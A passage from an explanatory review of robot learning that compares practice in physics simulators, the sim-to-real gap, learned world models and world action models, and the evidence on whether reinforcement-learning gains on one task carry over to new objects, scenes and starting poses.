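A simulator can also copy the whole scene halfway through an attempt, which is impossible in a real kitchen. *Z-1* (Zioneer Robot Team, 2026) uses this to improve credit assignment. Suppose a robot has to turn on a tap. If 16 attempts each make their own approach, some will fail because the approach was bad, and it is hard to learn from the scores how to turn the tap. In *Z-1*, one attempt makes the approach, the software copies the simulator's state, and the other attempts continue from that copy. Differences in their scores then come from what the robot did at the tap.

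Z-1 also gives quicker successes higher scores. If a success loses 1 per cent of its value for each action chunk, one that takes 20 chunks scores 0.82 and one that takes 40 scores 0.67. When every attempt in a group succeeds, each attempt's advantage is its score minus the slowest attempt's score, so if the 40-chunk attempt is the slowest, these two get 0.15 and 0. The team also tried giving slow successes negative advantages. The robot became faster, but its success rate rose more slowly.

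The team started from π0.5, fine-tuned it on 1,199 public demonstrations and tested it on 24 household tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark. Practice raised average success from 67.4 to 80.6 per cent. Success on sink and tap tasks rose from 63.2 to 94.3 per cent, while microwave tasks stayed at 94.8 per cent and stove tasks remained difficult. All reported results come from the simulator.

*The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) distinguishes simulators that train the policy for the real system from those that only help researchers design a method they will later apply to real data. Tests in the second role have to respect the limits of the real system. RIPT-VLA roughly does so, since a person can put objects back to within a few centimetres. Z-1 doesn't, because nobody can copy a real kitchen. Its gains will matter to a real robot only if a policy trained in the simulator also works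 outside it.

### Vedder's proposal

Vedder expects robots to depend on practice in simulation. In his plan, a model first learns by large-scale imitation, as language models did. Developers then rebuild a real scene in a physics simulator, let the model practise there, and return it to the real robot. He calls this "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", where "traditional" distinguishes physics simulators from world models.

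His argument has four premises:

1. Imitation at scale gives robots broad skills but leaves them unreliable.
2. People can't supply the missing reliability by correcting the robot on every new task.
3. Reinforcement learning can supply it, as it did for language models.
4. Physics simulators rebuilt from real scenes are the best place for that learning.

The results on new tasks and new robot arms support the idea that imitation provides breadth, and there is direct evidence that imitation has to come first. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) left simulated demonstrations out of the imitation stage, and the model then learned almost nothing from more than three million steps of practice in simulation.

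Vedder's second premise is correct, since corrections become harder to get as a robot improves. But a simulator can also make corrections easy to get. In the SimPT comparison, a planning program corrected the simulated failures, and imitating those corrections worked better than RECAP. Someone could therefore accept Vedder's case for simulators and still prefer imitation.

Robots differ most from language models in where they practise. A language model that practises on maths problems or code is doing the real task, so an answer that passes the test in training would also pass it later. A robot in a simulator handles only a simulated mug, and a grip that works there may fail on a real one. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) uses this gap to explain why AI has advanced so quickly in programming and mathematics but has changed other professions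 much less.

The main alternative to practising in simulation is practising on the robot itself, which HIL-SERL managed within hours. The best argument for simulators is that they can provide a variety of scenes that would be difficult to reproduce with real furniture. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, point out that real practice takes place in very few scenes, so a broadly trained VLA can become specialised to one table. In their simulated tests, a VLA that had practised in 50 scenes did 24.7 percentage points better in unfamiliar scenes than one that had practised in a single scene.

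### The sim-to-real gap

Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* defines the sim-to-real gap as the mismatch between

$$x_{t+1}^{\text{sim}}=f_{\text{sim}}(x_t,u_t,e)\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{t+1}^{\text{real}}=f_{\text{real}}(x_t,u_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, $u_t$ is the command, and $e$ stands for the simulator's settings, such as an object's mass.

The 300-gram glass described earlier needs 2.9 newtons from each finger when it is dry. In a simulator with only dry glasses, a policy that presses with 4 newtons from each finger succeeds every time, so practice doesn't teach it to press harder. If the real glass is damp and the coefficient of friction is 0.3, each finger needs 4.9 newtons, and the policy always drops the glass.

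Such errors matter during contact because forces change abruptly when things touch. A hand moving through the air can be 6 millimetres out of place without consequence, but a rigid gripper reaching down will hit a table that is 6 millimetres higher than expected. Hughes (2026) tested this in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, using a policy trained in a rigid-body simulator under varied conditions. On the raised table, the robot lifted the object in 36.7 per cent of attempts, and its safety system stopped it in 53.3 per cent. Replacing the gripper with a springy one, without retraining the policy, raised successful lifts to 63.3 per cent and cut safety stops to 16.7 per cent, so part of the remedy can be mechanical.

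Cloth and liquids are even harder to simulate. A shirt can bend anywhere, so a simulator has to track many points that pull and press on each other. Shi and colleagues' simulator handled only rigid objects, so it could not have represented the T-shirts, bending cardboard or coffee that RECAP's robots practised with.

A simulator's visual quality can matter as much as its physics. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gives real-robot results for VLAs trained in simulation on four tasks, such as pressing a bell and stacking bowls. With the default simulator, the robot succeeded in 41 per cent of 1,300 trials. Success fell to 35 per cent with extreme physics settings and 17 per cent with low visual quality. The robot did poorly at the hammering task with every setting, though, so these averages mostly describe tasks that tolerate small errors in force.

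### Varying the simulator, or fitting it to reality

The most common way to address the gap is domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's settings from one attempt to the next. If the glass's coefficient of friction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the 4-newton grip fails in 28 per cent of attempts, and practice pushes the policy towards 7.4 newtons, which always works. The disadvantage is that the robot becomes more cautious and squeezes dry glasses as hard as wet ones.

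The other approach is to measure the real object and set the simulator to match, which roboticists call system identification. With the coefficient set to 0.3, the policy learns that about 5 newtons is enough. But someone has to repeat the measurement for each new object, which can be slow. According to *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021), matching a simulated Rubik's cube to a real one can take weeks.

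Choi and colleagues relied mainly on varying the simulated scenes. They started from π0, which had learned by imitation from real recordings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turned task descriptions into layouts, and other software built 100 different scenes from them. The model practised in these scenes for five days on eight graphics processors, always picking up one object and putting it on another. Its success rate in simulation rose from 9.7 to 79.8 per cent. The practice also helped on a real arm, where success rose from 21.7 to 75 per cent in 240 trials of the original and trained models.

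Shi and colleagues got a much worse result from randomisation. When they heavily varied the textures of the table and background, π0.5 succeeded in only 10.9 per cent of real pick-and-place attempts. A model trained solely in their ordinary simulation reached 6.3 per cent. The contrast with Choi and colleagues shows that transfer depends heavily on how developers build and vary the simulator, but it doesn't identify a cause because the robots and scenes also differed.

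Their own method keeps real data in the training throughout. The model first copies a mixture of 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. It then practises in simulation while minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\text{real demonstrations})$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the real demonstrations hold the policy in place. A habit that works only in the simulator raises the second term if it conflicts with what the operators did. The average success rates on a real robot, in per cent over four tasks, were:

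| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying real demonstrations | 9.1 | 26.7 |
| Copying real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0 | 45.9 |
| The same, followed by practice in simulation | 64.0 | 66.1 |

Practice therefore added about 20 points to what the simulated demonstrations had provided. The gains were uneven. π0.5's success rate at opening the drawer rose from 10 to 65 per cent, but it still pushed the correct cube only 18.3 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues tested one trained model per condition, with 20 attempts on each drawer task, so the individual figures are rough.

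*VLaRL* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Vedder's proposal, because it rebuilt real scenes in a simulator from 32 demonstrations per task. As in PLD, the VLA stays fixed and a small network learns to correct its movements. This network also receives the force measured at the robot's wrist. Simulated images produce different activity inside the VLA from real ones, so the team trained another network to shift the simulated activity towards real activity during practice. Without that step, the corrections transferred much less well.

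Saito and colleagues tested two VLAs on four tasks each, with 40 real trials per condition, and the corrections helped in all eight cases. With one VLA, success in button pressing rose from 67.5 to 100 per cent and in block pushing from 22.5 to 50. However, simulated success rates predicted the size of the gain poorly. Before any practice, the same VLA did far better at cup stacking on the real robot than in simulation, and the corrections then added little. A developer who used simulated success rates to decide which task to practise could easily have chosen the wrong one.

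Developers have other ways to narrow the gap. The newsletter article *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* describes a policy that was trained to work in four simulators, which model contact and friction differently, and then ran on a real humanoid without fine-tuning. It also reports an 86 per cent transfer rate without further training for SplatSim, which rebuilds real scenes from millions of fuzzy coloured blobs so that they look realistic. Companies have begun to sell this kind of reconstruction. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) announces the company's acquisition of SceniX, which turns real tasks into simulated ones for training and testing.

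### Why walking transfers more easily

Simulated practice has already succeeded with walking robots. Interconnects' *Pretraining quadrupeds* describes it as becoming the main way to get four-legged robots to walk. Lee cites the company Figure, which trained a humanoid to walk in simulation and reported that the policy worked on the real robot "with no tweaks or changes".

A walking policy mostly needs a good model of the robot's own body and the ground. Engineers can measure the body once, whereas a robot that handles objects keeps encountering new ones with unknown weight and friction. Walking policies can also run without cameras. A lecture from Stanford (2026) describes a common method in which a teacher policy practises with information available only in simulation, such as ground friction, and a student policy learns to copy the teacher's actions using its own recent joint angles and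 motion readings. A slipping foot shows up in those readings within a step or two, so the student can adjust its gait. A VLA depends on images, so it also faces the visual gap.

Walking also leaves more room for error. A foot that lands a centimetre from its target usually still holds the robot up, and the next step can correct the error, but a plug that is a centimetre off won't go into its socket. The three real-robot studies of simulated practice by Choi, Shi and Saito and their colleagues covered picking, pushing, pressing, stacking and drawers, but not cloth, liquids or tight insertions.

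## World models that predict the results of actions

Engineers write the rules of a physics simulator by hand, and their rules for cloth and liquids are still crude. A world model instead learns from recordings how a scene changes when a robot moves. With enough recordings of crumpling shirts, it might predict how a new shirt will crumple without anyone writing rules for the fabric.

In its basic form, a world model learns the probability of the images that follow a planned run of actions:

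$$p(o_{t+1:t+H}\mid o_{\le t},\;a_{t:t+H-1})$$

where $o$ stands for observations, $a$ for actions and $H$ for the number of steps ahead. A VLA learns

$$\pi(a_{t:t+H-1}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction. The action is an input to the world model and the output of the VLA.

Developers can train an imitation policy and a world model on the same recordings. The imitation loss doesn't depend on the result of an action, whereas a world model has to predict it. But a world model alone doesn't choose actions. Developers use its predictions to compare candidate actions, to simulate an environment where a policy can practise, or to train one network that outputs both images and actions.

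### LeCun's case

Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of world models. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025), which he co-wrote at Meta, argues that people use an internal model of the world to predict the effects of their actions, which lets them plan in unfamiliar situations. Machines should be able to do the same, but robots produce too little interaction data to learn such a model from scratch. A system therefore has to "learn to understand the world and learn to act largely by observation", an aim the paper takes from LeCun's earlier work.

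LeCun also argues that a world model should predict a compressed representation of a scene instead of its pixels. A model that generates video has to get every pixel right, including unpredictable details such as the position of each blade of grass in a field. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a representation that can keep the path of a moving object and leave out the grass.

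Like the critics who want robots to learn from their own attempts, LeCun thinks a robot must predict the consequences of its actions. But he expects it to learn most of what it needs from videos of people and objects, with a little robot data to connect the predictions to motor commands.

Compression can also hinder precise work, because the representation may drop a detail that matters. V-JEPA 2 controls robots from images 256 pixels wide. If the camera's view covers a metre of table, each pixel covers about 4 millimetres, so shifting a plug a millimetre off its socket would hardly change the image, let alone the representation.

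### Choosing actions by predicting their results

Assran and colleagues put the idea to work on a robot arm in four steps:

1. They pre-train an encoder, a network that turns video into a representation, on more than a million hours of internet video. Software hides parts of each clip, and the network predicts the representation of the hidden parts. The targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Without this arrangement, the encoder could make the task trivial by giving every video the same representation.
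2. They freeze the encoder and train a second network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from DROID. It receives the current representation, the gripper's position and an action, and predicts the next representation a quarter of a second later. The recordings include failures, and the team doesn't tell the network which ones failed.
3. At work, the robot gets a picture of the goal, such as a cup in the gripper. Software samples 800 candidate actions, predicts the result of each, and keeps the ones whose predicted results are closest to the goal. It then samples 800 more near those, and does this ten times in all.
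4. The robot carries out the best action, takes a new picture and plans again.

The distance that the software minimises is

$$E(a_{1:T})=\lVert P(a_{1:T};\,s,z)-z_{\text{goal}}\rVert_1$$

where $P$ is the predicted representation after the actions $a_{1:T}$, $s$ is the gripper's position, and $z$ and $z_{\text{goal}}$ represent the current picture and the goal picture.

The predictions don't have to be very accurate, because the robot plans again after each movement. In one test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres, but the model predicted that a movement of about 5 centimetres would end closest to the goal. A robot that moves half the remaining distance each time still reaches the goal.

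The team tested the system in two laboratories that contributed nothing to DROID. They compared it with Octo, a VLA from 2024 that they fine-tuned on all of DROID. The success rates below are in per cent, with 20 attempts for each object:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the empty gripper to a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Carry a cup to a position | 15 | 75 |
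| Carry a box to a position | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

The table shows that a system with no reward, no task labels and no practice on these robots can handle objects reasonably well. It doesn't show that planning beats copying, because Octo is an old baseline and later VLAs such as π0.5 are much stronger. The team also helped the system by trying several camera positions and keeping one that worked, and by supplying pictures of the intermediate stages for picking and placing.

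Planning is also slow. Each action takes 16 seconds to choose, so a pick-and-place of 18 actions takes nearly five minutes. When Assran and colleagues tried the same search with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generation model, it took four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place. Planning further ahead is harder because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

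The world model's weights stay the same while the robot works. Planning improves the robot's control by comparing possible results before each movement, but a failure such as dropping a cup doesn't improve the model's next prediction. For the model to learn from the robot's own attempts, developers would have to add them to the training recordings and retrain it.

### Practising inside predictions

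A policy trained in advance can act immediately, without a search. DayDreamer, which Wu, Escontrela and colleagues presented in 2022, trains such a policy with a learned world model instead of a physics simulator. The world model learns from recordings of the robot's actions and their results to predict compressed future states and rewards. The policy practises on the predicted sequences, then collects new recordings for the next round of training. A four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk this way in about an hour, without anyone resetting it. Because the recordings come from the robot's own attempts, the model's predictions improve in the situations the policy encounters.

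*VLA-RFT* (2025) uses a video-prediction model instead of a simulator to post-train VLAs. The VLA earns more reward when the predicted results of its movements resemble a successful recording. The number of practice attempts then depends on computing power rather than robot time.

A policy that practises inside a world model's predictions can learn to exploit their mistakes. The robot that drops a hammer 16 per cent of the time does so because it sometimes grips too far back. If every recording shows a firm grip, a world model trained on them has no examples of a dropped hammer to learn from. The policy could then succeed every time inside the predictions, so practice would not teach it to aim further forward. DayDreamer avoids this because its recordings include the robot's own failures. Assran and colleagues list practice inside V-JEPA 2's predictions as a possible way to shorten its planning.

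### Predicting images and actions together

World action models combine the two kinds of output. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, introduced one called DreamZero, which Nvidia built from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Leaving out the arm's joint positions, which the network also receives, it learns

$$p(o_{t:t+H},\,a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{\le t},\ell)=p(o_{t:t+H}\mid o_{\le t},\ell)\;\,p(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{\le t+H})$$

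The first factor on the right predicts what a video of the robot doing the task would look like. The second predicts which movements would produce that video, a problem called inverse dynamics. One network learns both by flow matching on images and actions together. Ye and colleagues argue that with this approach the robot has less to learn from its own recordings, because the video generator has already learned a lot about how things move, while a VLA starts from a network trained on still pictures and text.

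V-JEPA 2's planner supplies an action and gets back its predicted result. A world action model such as DreamZero instead receives an instruction and predicts how the task will go if the robot does what operators do, along with the matching movements. This avoids a search at run time, which Ye and colleagues count as a main advantage, but the model never compares the action with an alternative.

DreamZero predicts video and movement in 1.6-second chunks. While the robot moves, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's record of the scene, so mistakes in the video don't build up from one chunk to the next. A simple version needed 5.7 seconds to compute each chunk, so the robot would have stood still most of the time. Ye and colleagues cut this to 150 milliseconds on two high-end Nvidia processors, partly by removing noise from each prediction in one step instead of four.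 Using one step lowered average progress on a table-clearing task from 83 to 74 per cent.

They trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of teleoperated recordings from one type of two-armed robot, in 22 places such as homes, supermarkets and offices. The recordings covered many different activities with little repetition. The team then tested the robot in new places with new objects, and gave credit for partly finished tasks:

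| Average progress on the two-armed robot (per cent) | DreamZero | Best pre-trained VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task in the recordings | 62.2 | 27.4 |
| Tasks absent from the recordings | 39.5 | 16.3 |

The tasks absent from the training data included ironing and untying shoelaces. The VLAs had trained on thousands of hours of other robot data before learning from the same 500 hours, and they often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. Full success was much rarer than partial progress. On a single-armed robot, DreamZero completed 9 of 40 attempts at unfamiliar tasks, compared with 5 for Nvidia's VLA GR00T N1.6 and 3 for π0.5.

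Most of DreamZero's failures began in the predicted video. If the video showed the gripper closing beside the object, the robot closed it there. A larger video model improved performance. On simple picking and placing, the 14-billion-parameter version made 50 per cent progress, compared with 21 per cent for a 5-billion-parameter version. VLAs of similar sizes, trained on the same data, made no progress.

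Such a model can also learn from videos that contain no motor commands. Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks, and average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3 to 54.3 per cent. The standard errors are 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

DreamZero trains only on demonstrations and other people's videos, not on the results of its own attempts. Ye and colleagues expect it, like other policies that learn by copying, to be weak at tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

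### Whether the robot needs to predict images while it works

Generating video takes most of a world action model's time, and in 2026 several teams asked whether a robot needs the video. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated two possible benefits of predicting video. Predicting images might teach the network about motion and contact during training, and the predicted images might guide the robot at run time.

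Their model, Fast-WAM, learns to predict future images and actions, but the part that outputs actions can't see the future images. At run time the team drops the image prediction, and the network processes the current picture once. They compared it with versions that do predict images at run time and with one that never learned to, using simulated household tasks from LIBERO and two-armed tasks from another benchmark, RoboTwin. The success rates in per cent were:

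| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts images in training only (Fast-WAM) | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Predicts images and actions together at run time | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Predicts images first, then actions, at run time | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Never predicts images | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Leaving out image prediction at run time made almost no difference, but leaving it out of training lowered scores by 4 to 8 points. The difference was larger when a real robot folded towels, where the version that never predicted images succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. On that task, Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to compute its movements, while the version that predicted images first took 810. Yuan and colleagues conclude that image prediction probably helps mostly during training. However, π0.5, a VLA with extensive robot pre-training, folded the towels best, so image prediction isn't the only source of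 skill.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, went further and removed image generation from training as well. Their recipe, the Just Action Model, adds one term to the usual action loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,\big(1-\cos(\hat g,g)\big)$$

$g$ is a frozen encoder's description of a later picture in the recording, $\hat g$ is the network's prediction of that description from the current picture, $\cos$ measures how closely the two match, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. After training, the team discards the small module that predicts $\hat g$.

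On LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark with altered scenes, success was 45.6 per cent with the action loss alone, 55.3 per cent with Fast-WAM's image generation, and up to 64.5 per cent with the new term. The improvement depended on predicting the future. When Yu and colleagues used a description of the current picture as the target, success was 44.6 per cent, against 55.6 per cent with future pictures and the same encoder. The training method also worked with an ordinary vision-language model, the usual starting point for a VLA, with a success rate of 81.1 per cent. The difference between a VLA and a world action model may therefore matter less than whether training includes the recorded future. Neither method in the main comparison generated images at run time, so the result doesn't show what that would have added.

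Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *iWAM* in November and found a very different result from Yuan and colleagues. They trained two models on DROID, Fast-WAM and a version that generates future images first, using the same video model and the same size of action network. In tests on tasks in places that weren't in the data, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2 per cent of simulated attempts and 13.3 per cent of attempts on a real robot, while the version with images succeeded in 96.7 and 80.0 per cent. Fast-WAM could still do part of a three-block task, putting at least one block in a bowl in 80 per cent of its attempts. But it never placed all three, and it sometimes moved objects that the instruction didn't mention.

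The two sets of results are compatible if predicted images matter mainly in unfamiliar settings. The video model had learned from a huge variety of videos, so it could still predict a plausible future in a new kitchen, and the action network only had to follow it. Fast-WAM's action network had to generalize to the new kitchen without a predicted future to follow. On LIBERO-Pro, where the tasks change less, the gap was only 3 to 7 points. Benchmarks that resemble the training data can therefore fail to show most of the value of prediction.

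Kapoor and colleagues don't conclude that the robot needs finished images, and their own method replaces them with a shortcut. A video generator turns random noise into a future over many small steps, and each noise pattern corresponds to one particular future. They train the generator to cover the whole distance in one step, in either direction:

1. In training, the network converts the recorded future back into its noise pattern.
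2. It then takes one step forward from that pattern, and the action network learns the operator's movements from the activity inside the generator.
3. At run time, the network starts from random noise, takes the same single step and outputs movements. It never produces a picture.

The backward step keeps the prediction consistent with the recorded movements. If training used random noise instead, the generator might predict that the gripper closes early around the arms of a pair of tongs, when the recorded operator closed it later at the hinge. The action network would then learn to pair one future with the movements from another. The shortcut succeeded in 93.3 per cent of simulated attempts, and a faster variant succeeded in 85.0 per cent of real ones. The method ran about six times as fast as generating the images.

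*Foresight Without Seeing* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026) provides separate evidence that partial predictions are enough. Its method gives the action network the video model's internal activity for future moments, without finishing the images, and trains that activity to reflect changes caused by the robot's movements. Together, these two changes raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 53.6 to 76.7 per cent, although each did little alone.

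Predicted images may help least during grasping and placing, the stage that matters most to critics of imitation learning. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 real trials on tasks such as handing over plates and packing objects. When the robot had access to predicted futures, a smaller share of its failures occurred while it searched for or approached an object, and a larger share occurred during grasping and placing. These shares don't show whether grasping itself got better or worse, but they fit the idea that video is good at showing where to go and poor at showing how hard to press.

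### Adding outcomes to a world action model

None of these world action models learns from whether its own movements worked. *AWAM-0* adds this feedback from attempts in a simulator. Its language model, which has fixed weights, breaks the task into a series of simple instructions, such as "use both arms to pick up the roller". A world action model then predicts the future for each instruction and outputs the movements. A small extra module uses the predicted future to estimate whether the step will succeed, whether objects will touch and what might go wrong.

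After learning from demonstrations, the model goes through this cycle:

1. The language model proposes several instructions for the same moment in a task.
2. The simulator returns to that moment each time, and the robot attempts each instruction once.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the movements that led to good results more probable.
4. The module that judges predicted futures trains on what actually happened.
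5. The language model sees the results and proposes new instructions.

At run time, the module's estimates can stop a bad plan before the robot moves. In one example, the predicted future showed the gripper knocking a block out of place. The language model revised the plan to raise the gripper, and the block stayed where it was.

The part that predicts images has fixed weights during reinforcement learning, so if it predicts a physically wrong future, the failed attempt won't correct it. Only the movements and the judgment of the predicted future improve.

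This reinforcement learning stage produced a small gain, raising average success from 36.0 to 38.2 per cent on BiCoord, a simulated benchmark of 18 two-armed tasks. If each figure comes from 100 attempts per task, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six. The gain may depend on the number of alternative instructions per moment, since success stayed at 36.0 per cent with one and reached 38.5 per cent with five.

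On a real robot, *AWAM-0* succeeded in 81.3 per cent of 150 attempts at tabletop tasks and π0.5 in 61.3 per cent. The largest gap was on arithmetic and logic puzzles, where a separate planner would probably help most, so these results provide little evidence about the value of learning from outcomes.

### Predicting what a different action would do

A planner needs correct predictions for actions that nobody took, and successful recordings can leave those predictions undetermined. Suppose a hand is $x$ centimetres from a target and an action $a$ changes the distance to $x+a$. The operator always covers half the remaining distance, so $a=-x/2$ and the next distance is always $x/2$. Each of the rules below fits every recording perfectly. They disagree only when somebody nudges the action by a centimetre, which really changes the next distance by a centimetre:

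| Rule for the next distance | Predicted change from a 1 cm nudge | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| $x+a$ (correct) | 1 cm | 0 |
| $x/2$ (ignores the action) | 0 cm | 1 |
| $-a$ | −1 cm | 2 |
| $2x+3a$ | 3 cm | 2 |

More recordings from the same operator wouldn't help, because they would fit all four rules too. If the operator's hand shook a little, only the correct rule would still fit the recordings.

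Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, turned this into a test. In a simulator, they run a sequence of actions and record where everything ends up. They return to the same starting point, nudge the first action, leave the rest unchanged and record the new result. They then ask the world model for both predictions and calculate

$$\text{error}=\frac{\lVert\hat\Delta-\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

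where $\Delta$ is the true change and $\hat\Delta$ the predicted one. If a nudge really moves a cube 2 centimetres further and the model predicts 1 centimetre, the error is 0.5. A score of 1 means that the model might as well have ignored the nudge, and a higher score is worse than ignoring it.

By design, a model that always predicts the cube will be 3 centimetres too far left has zero error on this test if it correctly predicts the change from a nudge. For choosing between two pushes, predicting the change accurately is often more useful than predicting the exact position.

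The team took a published world model called TD-MPC2 and retrained only the part that predicts the next state. Each version got 100,000 steps of experience from one of three sources:

- successful runs by an expert policy;
- runs by the same policy with random noise added to its actions;
- movements that covered the workspace in an even grid.

They tested the versions on two simulated tasks, pushing a cube to a goal and inserting a peg, with 34,400 combinations of starting point and nudge per task. Five steps after the largest nudge, the errors were:

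| Training data | Pushing a cube | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|
| Successful expert runs | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| Expert runs with added noise | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Even grid of movements | 2.32 | 1.53 |

The noise reduced the error by 16 per cent on pushing and 48 per cent on peg insertion. On peg insertion, the model trained only on successful runs did worse than one that ignored the nudge. A planner using the model trained only on successful runs could choose the wrong correction.

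Varied actions alone didn't help. The grid data had the most varied movements but gave the worst predictions, probably because few of those movements touched the objects in useful ways. The data have to include alternative actions close to what a competent robot would do.

The benefit of training with noise also depended on how far ahead the model predicted. On the pushing task, the model trained with noise did better at three to five steps but worse at one, two and ten. At one step, its error was about 1.3, compared with about 0.8 for the model trained without noise. On the peg task, it had lower error at every horizon, but after ten steps both models' errors were above 1.

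Gaggar and colleagues read positions out of the model's compressed state with a simple linear formula, which contributes to every score, so even perfect predictions would score about 0.3 on pushing and 0.2 on peg insertion. They tested only one model on two simulated tasks, and they leave open whether a lower error makes plans succeed more often. The test needs exact resets, so nobody can yet run it on a real robot.

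The study is small, but it points to a gap in the recordings used to train most world action models. Fast-WAM's image-predicting part never receives the action, so it cannot learn what a different action would do. In its team's comparison, DreamZero made 50 per cent progress on simple tasks when trained on varied data, against 33 per cent with the same number of hours of repetitive recordings. But the variety was in the tasks and places, and the operators were still trying to do each task well. V-JEPA 2's recordings include failures, which may partly explain why it can plan with so little robot data.

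Developers could get the missing alternatives by adding small random movements to demonstrations, as Zhang and colleagues did to teach recovery, or by keeping the robot's own attempts, which also include larger mistakes. A world model can learn from a failed attempt without anyone scoring it, because it is trained to predict the next image. It therefore needs fewer human judgments than RECAP, but it still needs data from robots acting and sometimes failing.

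## Whether practice on one task improves others

Practice on a single task can be quick. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) refined VLAs until they succeeded in all 30 attempts on every task tested, using an average of 19.1 minutes of robot practice data per task. At that rate, a household robot with 1,000 jobs to learn would need about 320 hours of data. Collecting it would take about 2,500 hours if resets and other overhead took up the same share of time as in Physical Intelligence's Ethernet task. Somebody would also have to set up every job, and perhaps set it up again when the household replaced objects such as mugs.

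If practice on one task also improves others, robots need less practice in total. Otherwise, the amount of practice they need grows with the number of tasks, and the result is a set of specialist models, like the ones Physical Intelligence trained separately for each task with π*0.6. The value of a feedback loop in post-training therefore depends on whether its gains carry over to new objects, places, tasks and robots.

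### New objects

Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, a write-up the robot maker published in June 2026, tested whether practice with one kind of item helps with others. The robot's task was to take an item from a cluttered tote and hand it to a person, and it practised for about three days using only water bottles. Its success rate on bottles rose from 80 to 98 per cent, and its throughput rose by 85 per cent. Throughput also rose by 40 per cent on snack cans and by 13 per cent on small soft bags. Humanoid says the gain on bags was small partly because the starting policy already handled them well and partly because they need a different grasp.

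This is a vendor's result, but Humanoid used the original policy for about one in ten attempts throughout practice and measured every gain against those attempts. In one run, the reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the original policy improved just as much because conditions around the robot had changed. The robot had already learned to pick up the cans and bags by copying demonstrations, though, so practice on bottles improved an existing skill.

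Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, obtained a less encouraging result from practice on one object. In simulation, they let π0.5 practise picking up household objects, in training sets that ranged from one task to 144. Each task was one object in one scene. They compared three ways of learning from the attempts:

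- fine-tune the VLA on successful attempts only;
- leave the VLA unchanged, train a value function on all the attempts, and use it to pick the best of 32 movements that the VLA proposes;
- use the value function to train the VLA itself.

Practice on a single task made the robot worse at picking up unfamiliar objects. With more tasks, the two methods that used a value function began to help, raising success by as much as 39 percentage points on objects the robot had not practiced with. Copying successful attempts helped much less.

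Practice on one object mainly improves performance on others that need a similar grasp. With a value function, practice with a spatula improved handling of a knife more than practice with a box did. When the value function only picked among the VLA's proposals, success with wine bottles rose from 24 to 44 per cent after soap dispensers and salt shakers were added to the training set. Humanoid's larger gain on cans than on bags is consistent with this pattern.

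The largest training set required 200 attempts per task, or 28,800 in all. At half a minute each, these attempts would take 240 hours on one real robot or 15 hours on a fleet of 16.

### New places and starting positions

A new kitchen mostly changes what the camera sees, but a new object can change how the fingers have to close. In tests by Korniak and colleagues, practice improved results by up to 58 points when the robot handled objects it had practised with in new scenes. Practising with varied objects also helped in new scenes, but practising in varied scenes, even 16 of them, hardly helped with new objects.

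Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared practice with copying on a simulated task, putting an object on a plate. One version of a VLA copied 16,000 demonstrations, beyond which more data stopped helping. The other copied only 140 and then practised with PPO. Both trained with 16 objects on 16 tables. The success rates in per cent were:

| Test condition | Copying | Practice |
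|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Unfamiliar table | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Unfamiliar object | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| Arm starts in an unfamiliar pose | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Object moves during the attempt | 28.6 | 74.5 |

On an unfamiliar table, both versions kept about nine-tenths of their normal success, so practice made the model no more robust to a new background. But when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, the version trained by copying kept 43 per cent of its normal success, while the version trained with practice kept 85 per cent. The robot had visited many more positions during its own attempts than the demonstrations covered, and it had learned to recover from failed grasps.

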